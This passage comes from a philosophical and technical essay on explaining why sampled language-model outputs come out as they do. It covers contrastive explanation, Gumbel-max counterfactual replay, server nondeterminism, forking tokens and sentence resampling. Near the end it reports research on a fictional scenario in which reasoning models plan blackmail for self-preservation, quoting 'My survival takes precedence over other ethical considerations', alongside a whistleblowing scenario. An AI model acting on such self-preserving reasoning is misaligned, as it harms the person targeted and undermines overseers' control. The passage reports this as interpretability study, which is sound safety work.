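In CON, the mechanism explains the outcome, and the probabilities are a condition it has to meet. Hicks and Wilson (*How chance explains*, 2021) also distinguish an outcome's chance from what explains the outcome. On their view, when a die lands on five, the roll explains the result, and the one-in-six chance explains why the roll can explain it. The explanation is only partial, because the roll didn't guarantee a five. Similarly, the request and the network would partly explain the séance joke, and the probability of 0.3 would explain why they can.

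### Is the condition too strict?

CON allows an unlikely answer to be explained in contrast to a less likely one. For example, the mechanism can explain why the model wrote a token with a probability of 0.05 rather than one with a probability of 0.01. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, almost any token the sampler picks will have thousands of less likely rivals. Sober also agrees with Salmon that a process can explain an improbable outcome when the question has no foil.

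However, people are especially likely to ask about the contrasts that CON rules out. When a model gives an unlikely answer, people often expected a more likely one, and under CON there is no explanation of why the model didn't give it. This is inconvenient, but a reasonable question about a chance event may still have no answer.

An example from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which Gijsbers discusses, supports the inequality. Suppose someone releases gas from a small container into a room. Statistical mechanics, which describes the behaviour of large numbers of molecules, implies that the gas is overwhelmingly likely to spread. Strevens argues that the theory can't explain the gas staying in one small region as well as it explains the gas spreading. His argument is about plain explanations, but it seems at least as strong for contrastive ones. The theory explains why the gas spread rather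 than staying where it was. If the gas had stayed, it would be strange to use the same theory to explain why it stayed rather than spreading.

A more serious problem is that Hempel's threshold, which Sober rejects for plain explanations, returns when the foil is that E didn't happen. CON then requires Pr(E) > 1 − Pr(E), so Pr(E) must be above 0.5. The mechanism can explain why the model told the atoms joke rather than the séance joke, and why it told it rather than the bear joke. But it can't explain why the model told the atoms joke rather than one of the other two, because their combined probability is 0.5, the same as that of the atoms joke.

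Sober says that asking why something happened rather than not often fails to identify a definite question. But he applies CON to such a question when he denies that syphilis explains why a patient got paresis rather than avoiding it. Hicks and Wilson disagree with him about such questions. They expect that we will sometimes be unable to explain why one chance outcome occurred rather than another, but still able to explain why it occurred rather than not.

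Under CON, a tiny difference in probability can also decide whether a token has an explanation. The rounding differences that Thinking Machines found on busy servers could make a token slightly less likely than its rival instead of slightly more likely, and the explanation would disappear. This matters less if explanations come in degrees. Sober suggests measuring explanatory power by Pr(E) − Pr(A), though he warns that a single number may not capture it. On this measure, the explanation for a token that is barely ahead has almost no power, so losing it makes little difference. Even for the séance joke over the bear joke, the measure is only 0.1.

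The causal requirement seems too strict to us when X is a single word. "Spooky" makes the séance joke more likely than the bear joke, so it seems a good explanation of why the model told the one rather than the other. But Sober treats a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect, and "spooky" leaves the probability of the bear joke at 0.2. So the word didn't cause the model not to tell the bear joke, and under a strict reading of CON it can't explain the contrast.

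For single factors, we would replace the causal requirement with a directional version of Hitchcock's test. The factor must raise the odds of E over A, and E must end up more likely than A. By this test, "spooky" explains why the model gave the séance joke rather than the bear joke, but not why it gave the séance joke rather than the atoms joke.

### What a deterministic theory adds

Sober uses CON to compare deterministic and probabilistic theories of the same set of possible outcomes. A true deterministic theory gives the actual outcome a probability of 1 and every other outcome a probability of 0, so it explains why that outcome happened rather than any of the others. A true probabilistic theory can do this only if the actual outcome was more likely than every other. Otherwise, it cannot explain why the actual outcome happened rather than one that was at least as likely. If all the outcomes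 are equally likely, it explains none of the contrasts.

With three jokes, each run has two contrasts to explain. For the spooky request, the probabilistic theory explains both if the model tells the atoms joke, one if it tells the séance joke, and neither if it tells the bear joke. Over many runs, the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 1.3 out of 2. Under greedy decoding, the model would always tell the atoms joke, and a deterministic theory would explain both contrasts every time.

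Sober allows for objective probabilities between 0 and 1 even when the underlying process is deterministic, so on his view a deterministic theory and a probabilistic one can both be true of the same run. He considers both detail and unification to be virtues of an explanation. The deterministic explanation has more detail, but a single set of probabilities covers many runs, so he doesn't conclude that the deterministic explanation is always better.

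*Contrastive, Non-Probabilistic Statistical Explanations* (Glymour 1998) proposes another way to keep explanations contrastive, which is to explain how often something happens by deriving its frequency from a statistical description of the mechanism that produces it. In our example, the model tells the séance joke whenever the random number is between 0.5 and 0.8. About 30% of random numbers fall in that range, so about 30% of the answers are the séance joke. The explanation is contrastive because it identifies a definite cause for each kind of outcome. But it explains the frequency, and we can apply it to a particular joke only if we know the random number from that run. It therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Hitchcock and Sober over outcomes that are purely a matter of chance.

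### Temperature and the order of two tokens

Changing the temperature never reverses the order of two single tokens, because dividing their logit difference by a positive number can't change its sign. The table shows this for the spooky request, where one token decides the joke:

| Temperature | Odds of séance over atoms | Odds of séance over bear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
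| 2 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

As the temperature rises, both columns approach 1, which means even odds, but neither crosses it. The inequality in CON therefore gives the same result at every temperature. This is true only of single tokens, because changing the temperature can change which of two whole answers is more likely.

In the dog example, suppose someone raises the temperature from 0.5 to 2, and the model writes that the dog chased the car. The high temperature is the obvious explanation for why it wrote "car" rather than "cat", but the two accounts disagree about it. The temperature is relevant by Hitchcock's test, because raising it increases the share of "car" from about 2% to 28% if we consider only these two tokens. Under CON, it can't explain the contrast, because "cat" is more likely than "car" at every temperature.

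We think the temperature explains why the model writes "car" more often than before, and why "car" had a substantial chance on this run. But the odds were still about 2.6 to 1 in favour of "cat", so the temperature doesn't explain why the draw produced "car" instead of "cat".

### The logit difference and its change

The two accounts lead researchers to look at different numbers when they study a network. Let $d$ be the logit of E minus the logit of A. At a temperature of 1, the share of E is:

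$$\Pr(E \mid E \text{ or } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The share rises and falls with $d$. A word is therefore relevant by Hitchcock's test if adding it to the prompt changes $d$. Sober's inequality is true if $d$ is positive on the actual prompt. For the séance and atoms jokes, "spooky" raises $d$ from −1.95 to −0.51, so the word passes the relevance test, but the inequality fails because $d$ is still negative.

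Input erasure and activation patching both measure changes in the logit difference, so a high score is evidence of relevance, but it may not be enough to satisfy Sober's inequality. The patch in the Eiffel Tower example made $d$ positive, but even a perfect patch from the spooky request into the plain one would leave $d$ negative for the séance joke over the atoms joke.

A component that favours the atoms joke equally on both requests affects the sign but not the change, so comparing the requests would miss it. To test whether that component is relevant, we would have to compare the network with a version without it.

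Woodward would reject both accounts as explanations of a single answer, but he could accept both measurements, since $d$ and its change describe the probabilities.

The difference between the accounts is easy to miss under greedy decoding, because $d$ is positive for every foil except in a tie. When the model samples its answers, researchers need to check the sign of $d$ before they claim to have explained why it wrote one token rather than another.

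## The view that the sampler's noise completes the explanation

A computer's random numbers usually come from a program, though we have so far treated the draw as pure chance. On the run that ended in the séance joke, the sampler received the number 0.62, which could not have produced any other joke. Anyone who knows that number and the order of the jokes on the line from 0 to 1 can therefore explain exactly why this run produced the séance joke rather than the one about atoms.

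Railton refused such questions because there was nothing more to know, but here we can also know the random numbers. Two runs on the spooky request can differ in these numbers, which is the kind of difference Lipton's condition requires. Including the numbers also gives us a deterministic theory of the run, and Sober holds that such a theory, if true, explains every contrast between what happened and what didn't.

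Simmons points out that a coin toss works in a similar way. The position of the hand and the coin determines how the coin lands, but we think of the result as random because the way we toss coins hides which starting positions lead to heads. Similarly, a language model's output seems random to a user who never sees the seed. Even if the seed is unpredictable, it determines all the later random numbers.

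### Gumbel-max sampling

Two papers from 2024 turned this idea into a method. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, worked independently but chose the same sampler. It doesn't place the tokens on a line. Each token gets its own random number:

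1. Take the logit $z_i$ of every token, divided by the temperature if that isn't 1.
2. For every token, draw a separate number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail to the right. A program can do this by drawing $r$ between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln $r$).
3. Add each number to its token's logit and choose the token with the largest sum.

The numbers $g_i$ are the sampling noise. Once they are fixed, so is the token.

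This procedure gives every token exactly its softmax probability. The probability that a Gumbel number is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. For token $a$ to win with a sum of $x$, its own sum has to be $x$ and every other sum has to be smaller. Multiplying these terms together and integrating over all values of $x$ gives:

$$\Pr(a \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{z_a - x}\,\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big)\,dx = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

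For the jokes about atoms, the séance and the bear (A, B and C), we can take logits of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69 on the spooky request and 1.95, 0 and 0.69 on the plain one. The table shows three invented sets of noise, each used on both requests:

| Noise for A, B, C | Sums with "spooky" | Joke | Sums without | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 | 1.81, 2.60, 0.39 | B | 2.15, 1.50, 0.39 | A |
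| 0.2, 2.5, −0.3 | 1.81, 3.60, 0.39 | B | 2.15, 2.50, 0.39 | B |
| −0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.81, 2.10, 1.89 | B | 1.15, 1.00, 1.89 | C |

All three runs produce the séance joke on the spooky request, but they differ in what the model would have told without the word.

This sampler also lets us divide the result into parts. In the first row, the séance joke beats the atoms joke by 0.79. The plain request contributes a logit difference of −1.95, "spooky" adds 1.44, and the noise adds 1.30 (1.5 for the séance joke minus 0.2 for the atoms joke). Removing either the word or the noise would make the total negative, and the atoms joke would win. On the spooky request, the séance joke wins only if the noise adds more than 0.51, which happens with probability 0.375, the joke's share in the discussion of Hitchcock's test.

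### Replaying stored noise

To find out what the model would have written after a change, Chatzi and colleagues make the change and reuse the original noise. Storing the noise would take a number for every vocabulary token at each step, so they store the state of the random number generator instead, which takes only a few integers per step, and regenerate the noise from it.

Reusing the seed isn't enough to give each token its original noise. Suppose a model has written fifty tokens and we change the tenth. We then feed the first ten back in as part of the input and let the model continue. The old seed restarts the generator from the beginning, so the eleventh token gets the noise originally used for the first.

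The main example is a story that Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote about Captain Lyra, who searches for an island that grants one wish, finds gold there, and loses everything when she touches it. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the old one after a few words and ended with a goddess and the secret of eternal youth. With the original noise, the new story matched the old one word for word for about a sentence and a half. Then Maeve reached the island and wished for her lost love, a sailor called Eamon, who came back to her.

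On this run, the captain's name made the difference between a sad ending and a happy one, while deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words. Changing one word of the story would have been enough for the name to have this effect, because every later word then had a different text before it, so the result doesn't show that the model prefers happy endings for women called Maeve. The stored noise is also tied to positions in the text, so if the new version becomes one token longer, every later token gets noise meant for its neighbour.

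Chatzi and colleagues then tested the method on 2,000 questions from real conversations with chatbots. In separate trials, they replaced one random token in the first or second half of each answer and regenerated everything after it. They measured how close the new text was to the original by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Replayed noise gave closer texts than fresh noise did, for both models they tried and across a range of sampler settings.

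In another experiment, the models invented census records. Chatzi and colleagues then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. In Llama's records, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's incomes stayed the same or rose when they became men. Men and women had identical median incomes in the original records, so comparing the medians would have missed this. Chatzi and colleagues call the effect moderate, and the sample had only 114 invented people.

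### Inferring the noise afterwards

Usually nobody has stored the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues showed how to infer it from a finished text, if we have the network and assume that the text came from Gumbel-max sampling. At each position, the token in the text must have had the largest sum of logit and noise. Their procedure draws a value for that sum from its distribution, then draws the sums for all the other tokens, none of which may exceed it. Subtracting each token's logit from its sum gives the noise.

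Many sets of noise, including the three in the table, fit the same text. Inferring the noise from the text therefore gives a range of outputs the model might have produced, whereas using stored noise gives only one.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to test techniques for editing models. One technique, MEMIT, changes some of a network's weights to alter a single fact. They used it to make one version of GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome and another place koalas in New Zealand. They also tested techniques that shift a model's activations towards honesty or a different gender. Finally, they tested the training that turns a base language model into one that follows instructions.

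A precise edit should leave unrelated text unchanged. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues had the original model complete the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, inferred the sampling noise behind each completion, and replayed it in the edited model. MEMIT changed the completions least, but they still differed from the originals by 10 to 15% in edit distance. With the instruction-trained version of Llama 3, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. The original model described another man as director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the edited model described him as a politician. He was in fact an academic.

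They also looked at 75 sentences that did mention the Louvre and Paris. After the edit, the museum was in Rome in only 54.6% of the new versions and still in Paris in the rest. Other details changed too. A sentence in which Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108.

We find the Wikipedia results more convincing evidence of side effects. If the Louvre were in Rome, it might well have had a different founder, so a change of founder could be a sensible consequence of the edit. We would not expect moving a museum to affect an unrelated sentence. Still, edit distance exaggerates the side effects, because one changed token early in a sentence can change everything after it, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge.

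*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) rewrites students' summaries to show them a better version that still resembles their own. The system infers the noise that would have made a language model write the student's text, then replays that noise with a prompt for a higher- or lower-scoring summary. An adjustable setting controls how strongly the noise affects the result.

Four experienced English teachers compared these rewrites with ones from a model simply told to make minimal edits. In nearly half of the 200 comparisons, they saw no difference in similarity to the original. In the rest, they judged the replayed version closer 62% of the time. They found neither kind of rewrite significantly more useful overall.

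The students did not use Gumbel noise when they wrote. McNichols and colleagues say that the method describes a stand-in for the student's writing process and that Gumbel-max is a modelling choice. Their results show that replayed noise can keep two texts similar, which is useful but gives no reason to think the second text is what the writer would have produced.

### Four samplers with the same probabilities

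The same doubt applies to text from a language model. Suppose the model told the séance joke in response to the spooky request, and we want to know which joke it would have told with the same noise if the request had not included "spooky". We know the probabilities for both requests but not the random number.

Consider first a sampler that lays the jokes on a line in the order A, B, C. On the spooky request, B covers the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8, so the random number must lie there. On the plain request, A covers 0 to 0.7, B covers 0.7 to 0.8 and C covers the rest. The possible numbers therefore divide like this:

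$$\Pr(A) = \frac{0.7 - 0.5}{0.8 - 0.5} = \frac{2}{3} \qquad \Pr(B) = \frac{0.8 - 0.7}{0.8 - 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The model would probably have told the atoms joke, and it could not have told the one about the bear.

Now put the jokes in the order A, C, B. On the spooky request, B covers 0.7 to 1. On the plain request, A covers 0 to 0.7, C covers 0.7 to 0.9 and B covers 0.9 to 1:

$$\Pr(C) = \frac{0.9 - 0.7}{1 - 0.7} = \frac{2}{3} \qquad \Pr(B) = \frac{1 - 0.9}{1 - 0.7} = \frac{1}{3}$$

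Without "spooky", the model could not have told the atoms joke this time. It would probably have told the bear joke, because removing the word moves that joke's stretch of the line, even though it does not change the joke's probability.

With Gumbel-max, we have to average over all the noise that would have produced the séance joke, and all three jokes are possible. A fourth sampler could sort the jokes from most to least probable before laying them out, as a top-p sampling program might, since top-p requires the ranking anyway. The order is then A, B, C for the spooky request and A, C, B for the plain one.

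| Sampler | Atoms | Séance | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the order A, B, C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Line in the order A, C, B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Gumbel-max | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Line sorted by probability | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

All four samplers give the jokes the same probabilities as before on both requests, so sending each request a million times wouldn't reveal which sampler a company uses. The company could replace one with another and change which joke the model would have told without "spooky" in the request, while the frequencies stayed the same.

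Both 2024 papers acknowledge this problem and give reasons for choosing Gumbel-max. One reason is that it has a property called counterfactual stability. This means that if the probabilities change after the sampler has chosen a token, the choice can switch to another token only if that token's probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the original token's.

Samplers that use a line can violate this condition, which Gumbel-max never does. Say three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which change to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The third token covers 0.6 to 1 before the change and 0.7 to 1 after it. A random number of 0.65 selects the third token before the change and the second after it, although the second has lost half its probability and the third only a quarter. When Chatzi and colleagues tried a line with a fixed order, the replayed texts were less similar to the originals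 than with Gumbel-max, but more similar than with fresh noise.

Stability is an attractive condition, but it doesn't settle our example. Without "spooky", the probability of the séance joke falls to a third of what it was, that of the bear joke stays the same, and that of the atoms joke rises. Stability therefore permits a switch from the séance joke to either the bear joke or the atoms joke, and every row of the table is compatible with it. Gumbel-max also isn't the only stable sampler. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who found that stability can permit some of the switches it was meant to exclude.

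Ravfogel and colleagues' second argument starts from a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone described in 1927, in which a person adds random noise to the appeal of each option and picks the highest total. If a sampler works this way, with independent noise from the same distribution for every token, then only Gumbel noise produces the softmax probabilities when there are more than two tokens. This is a good reason to prefer Gumbel noise to other noise of that type, but it isn't evidence of how the software behind a particular answer worked. If that software instead picked a random point on a line divided among the tokens by probability, replaying Gumbel noise shows what a different sampler might have done.

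We conclude that only someone who knows both the noise and the sampler's code can say exactly what this run would have produced without "spooky". The question about the actual run is easier because it needs no second request, but the answer still depends on the code. A noise value of 0.62 gives the séance joke when the order is A, B, C and the bear joke when it is A, C, B.

### Does a random number make the joke intelligible?

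A critic can accept all of this and still feel that "because the number was 0.62" is no explanation. The number has nothing to do with what the jokes are about. The same number would have selected the bear joke if a programmer had listed the jokes in another order. Someone who learns the number can derive the joke but understands the model no better.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression, which gives a way to make this complaint precise. On their account, we understand a set of observations when we have found a regularity that lets us describe them more briefly, and purely random observations have no such regularity. The joke table briefly describes how thousands of runs behave, while a list of the random number from every run is about as long as the list of jokes it explains.

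The numbers are only pseudorandom, so a short program with a single seed can generate the whole list. By that standard, the seed compresses the data extremely well. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that not every compression helps us understand. Their example is a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but not obviously more enlightening. We think a seed, like a zip file, lets us reproduce the results without showing us any pattern in them that we could use elsewhere.

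The best reply is that the noise is more useful when we hold it fixed and change the prompt than when we cite it as part of the explanation. Suppose the sampler uses the order A, B, C, and we run the spooky request twice, with the number 0.62 the first time and 0.75 the second. Both runs produce the séance joke. With the same numbers but without "spooky" in the request, the first run would have produced the atoms joke, and the second would still have produced the séance joke. "Because you asked for a spooky one" is therefore a good explanation of the first run and a bad explanation of the second, even though the network and the probabilities are the same in both.

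Woodward would object to saying that "spooky" explained the joke, because the model might have told it without the word. If we have recorded the noise, we can check whether this run depended on the word, which is the test he proposes for explanations in general.

The reply holds only for the sampler the program actually used. If the program had sorted the jokes by probability, removing "spooky" would have changed the output of the run with 0.75 to the bear joke. The division of the margin into −1.95, 1.44 and 1.30 also exists only under Gumbel-max, because a sampler with a single random number has no separate noise for each joke.

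We accept the critic's point that the 0.62 completes the explanation, in the sense that it leaves nothing about the outcome open. We also accept the reply's point that most of what a person could learn from the explanation comes from the comparison we can make by holding that number fixed.

### Is the sampler part of the mechanism?

A researcher might object that all this concerns a few lines of ordinary code, when we want to understand the network. Mechanistic interpretability, the field behind activation patching, tries to explain what networks do through their internal workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it partly by requiring that its explanations be "model-level". They describe a network as a deterministic function and judge an explanation by how closely its steps match the network's activations at each layer.

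An explanation could pass that test perfectly and still not determine which joke the model told. No activation contains the number 0.62 during the draw. In a longer answer, later activations depend on the tokens already drawn, but not directly on the random numbers.

Simmons instead defines a language model as a probability distribution together with a sampling function, so the sampler is part of the model and the random number is an outside input, like the prompt. Suzuki and Wang's program $f$, which takes a prompt and a sequence of random numbers, has the same structure.

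We prefer this division for questions about particular answers. People who ask why a chatbot told them a joke want to know what produced it, and that includes the sampler. A researcher studying how the network represents jokes can reasonably leave the sampler out. In both cases, the 0.62 is an input the mechanism received on one occasion, like the word "spooky", rather than part of the mechanism.

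### Variation that nobody designed

Network and noise together determine the token only if the same request always produces the same logits. On real servers the logits can vary, and Thinking Machines traced differences between supposedly identical runs to rounding that changes with the number of requests a server handles at once.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same problem from the perspective of the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. To fix it, they built a deterministic mode that uses versions of the network's arithmetic that give the same result however many requests arrive together.

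A popular alternative explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), a blogger on software and AI, quotes Thinking Machines' reply that a typical run of the network often contains no step where that order matters. A changing load would affect CPUs and GPUs in the same way.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of variation from the sampling that designers intend. It cites research in which a model's accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs, even with sampling switched off. Different graphics chips, new software versions and unannounced model updates can also change the output. OpenAI lets users set a seed and returns a code that identifies the system's configuration, but promises only "mostly consistent" results.

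The two kinds of variation need different explanations. Designed randomness has known probabilities, so we can say that the séance joke had a 0.3 chance and was drawn at random. Nobody specified a distribution for the effects of server load. If those effects determine which answer the model gives, the explanation has to mention what other people were asking at the time.

For the three jokes, this will almost never matter, because a small shift in the boundary at 0.5 changes the joke only if the random number falls between the old boundary and the new one. A change is more likely in a long answer, because each token requires another draw. If rounding moved the boundaries enough to affect one draw in 10,000, about one in ten 1,000-token answers would change somewhere, even if every random number stayed the same. The rest of the text could then differ too.

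Joshi and colleagues argue against making identical output the normal goal, because one fixed answer hides the range of things a model might have written. They prefer stable probabilities, which small rounding errors hardly change. Stable probabilities are enough to explain the probability of 0.3. To replay a single run exactly, we need the original noise, the sampler's code, the same version of the model and arithmetic that gives the same logits again. A developer can arrange all of this in advance, though the model will run somewhat slower, but a user who wonders about last week's joke from a busy public service will probably have none of these things.

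## When the answer is settled: before the words or while they are drawn

A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of random draws, one for each token. A reader would learn very little from a complete record of the random numbers, because most of the draws probably change only the wording. If the answer is settled before the first word is drawn, the network's internal state explains it. But if an early token could easily have been different and the rest of the text followed from it, the explanation has to cite that draw.

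We can often tell whether an answer was settled before the words or while they were drawn by running the same prompt many times, without looking inside the network. Apart from small rounding differences, the runs differ only in their draws, so if they end in different answers, the draws must have caused the difference. If nearly all runs end in the same answer, the draws have little effect on it. For example, if 95% of runs reach the same answer, at most 10% can pass through a point where that answer has less than a 50% chance, because more than half of the runs that do so end in another answer, and only 5% of all runs end that way.

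The same test works in the middle of a text. In resampling, researchers keep the text up to some point, let the model continue it many times and count the outcomes. Unlike replayed noise, resampling uses fresh random numbers each time, so it measures how likely each outcome was from that point on, not what one particular run would have produced.

### Forking tokens

Suppose again that the model writes its jokes word by word, and that it tells the séance joke. After "Why", only that joke and the one about atoms are still possible. The next token is "don't" with probability 0.625 or "did" with probability 0.375.

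| Text so far | Atoms | Séance | Bear | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Why | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Why did | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Why did the | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |

Here "did" is a forking token, meaning that replacing it with another probable token greatly changes the distribution of final outcomes. After sampling "did", the model still has most of the joke to write, but no later draw can change which joke it tells.

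Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such tokens in the responses of GPT-3.5. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate one response by greedy decoding and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position.
2. At each position, take every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and generate 30 continuations from each.
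3. Have a second language model extract the final answer from every continuation. This gives an outcome distribution $o_{t,w}$ for each token $w$ at position $t$.
4. Average these distributions, weighting each by the probability of its token:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{text so far})\; o_{t,w}$$

In the joke example, the average after "Why" is 0.625 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.375 × (0, 1, 0), which gives the second row of the table.

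To detect sudden changes, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each distribution to its distance from the starting one, as in the last column. They then fitted straight segments to these distances, allowing jumps between segments. They reported a change point only if the data favoured at least one jump over none by more than nine to one. The analysis used about a million tokens per response, so they studied only around 30 questions for each task.

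| Task | Responses with a change point |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no puzzles about coin flips | 0% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 30% |
| Mathematics, open answers | 27% |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Short stories | 7% |

In six of the seven tasks, most responses had no change point, and in most of these the model confidently favoured a single answer throughout. The low figure for stories is weak evidence about their plots, because the prompt required each story to use one of two given endings.

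Some of the forks were at words that obviously mattered. One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Before the model wrote a name, its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. But the most likely next token was "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. The model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation from there ended in the wrong answer.

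Other forks were harder to foresee. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis at one point and $504 if it wrote another probable token instead. Both were wrong, although the correct answer, 21, had been the most likely one at the start.

With only 30 continuations per token, an apparent jump can be sampling noise. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that with much more resampling the curve becomes smooth at almost every position but still jumps at a few. Continuations are needed to tell whether a choice of token mattered. Looking for positions where the model gives several tokens similar probabilities would be simpler, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that this often fails because the competing tokens may be as close in meaning as "company" and "company's", so the draw affects only the wording.

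### Why a fork goes one way

Even at a fork, we can ask why the network favoured one token over the other. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found part of an answer in a general preference for common words. In every family of models they examined, one component of the final activations raises a token's logit according to how common the token is in ordinary text. They can therefore split the log-odds of two tokens, at a temperature of 1, into two parts:

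$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} \approx \lambda \log\frac{f_a}{f_b} + (c_a - c_b)$$

Here $f$ is a token's overall frequency, $\lambda$ measures how much the prediction relies on frequency at that point, and $c$ is the support a token gets from the context. Suppose a comma is 1,000 times as common as the word "invited", $\lambda$ is 0.3, and the context favours "invited" by 1.5. The comma is ahead by 0.3 × ln 1,000 − 1.5, or about 0.57. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.65 puts "invited" ahead by about 0.15.

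These numbers are invented, but Liu and colleagues describe a real case like this. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was asked how to share cookies at a birthday party. After "There are 4 friends" it wrote a comma, divided the cookies among the four friends and left out the host, which gave 18. The token "invited" had a probability of 16% but ranked behind the comma and "and". When Liu and colleagues multiplied $\lambda$ by 0.65 throughout, the model wrote "invited", counted the host and got the correct answer, 15.

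On 1,536 problems of this kind, the best of several settings for the same change reduced errors by 14.3%, while random changes of the same size only made the model worse. The best setting helped a little in all nine models, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two. The cookie problem is therefore an illustration, not evidence that common words cause most mistakes.

All of this used greedy decoding, so given the context, the preference for common words fully explains why the model wrote a comma rather than "invited". With ordinary sampling, the model would have written "invited" about one time in six, and the preference would explain only the probabilities.

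### Forks in a line of reasoning

Models that reason at length before they answer make many choices that take more than one token to express, such as whether to check a result. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled whole sentences. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve ten difficult mathematics problems and studied one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

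To measure a sentence's effect, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model could write a different one. The model often wrote the same thing in other words, so they counted only replacements that clearly differed in meaning. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers. If the model gets the right answer 80% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time with a different one, and always gives the same wrong answer when it errs, the importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

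Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had more effect than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, had ranked calculations highest. One problem shows why the methods can disagree. The model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, and it began by assuming that each of the five hexadecimal digits needs four binary digits. Interrupting the model before it multiplies may prevent it from answering 20, which makes the multiplication look important. But once the model has adopted the rule, it will probably do that multiplication whichever sentence comes next. The answer 20 is wrong because the first 6 needs only three binary digits, and the choice of rule explains this error better than the multiplication does.

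Bogdan and colleagues' results show that an answer can settle well before the model finishes writing. Their analysis left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. The results don't show how often answers are undecided at the start, because the researchers chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

A model may return to an idea after researchers remove it. So in *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea no longer came back, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They then measured a sentence's effect using only continuations in which its content never reappeared.

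Their main case was a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to protect itself. Sentences that gave self-preservation as a reason, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had little effect in four reasoning models. They disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, a value of 0.002 would correspond to a change in probability from 50% to about 53%. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. So a stated reason that seems to explain an outcome may have had almost no influence on it.

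Macar and colleagues also tried to deter the model by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. They wrote some of these sentences by hand, took some from other texts, and obtained others by resampling at the insertion point until the model produced a sentence with the desired meaning. The table shows what happened in the text just after the insertion, in the blackmail scenario and a similar whistleblowing scenario.

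| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences about half as often as handwritten ones, although the share of changed plans in the blackmail scenario was nearly the same for both. The difference was clearer in the final outcomes, where sentences from elsewhere had an average effect close to zero and resampled ones produced much larger reductions, up to 100% in some cases.

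The network has no record of who wrote a sentence. If a researcher had typed the same words the model produced by resampling, the continuations would have had the same probabilities. The difference between the effects of foreign and resampled sentences must therefore come from how well the words fit the text before them. Macar and colleagues found that foreign sentences often read as out of place, and the model ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. This is a good reason to choose foils that the model might have written. Bigelow and colleagues likewise consider only probable alternatives. Forcing the next word after "Billy woke up in a" to be "coconut" would certainly change the story, but it would tell us nothing about the choices the model faced.

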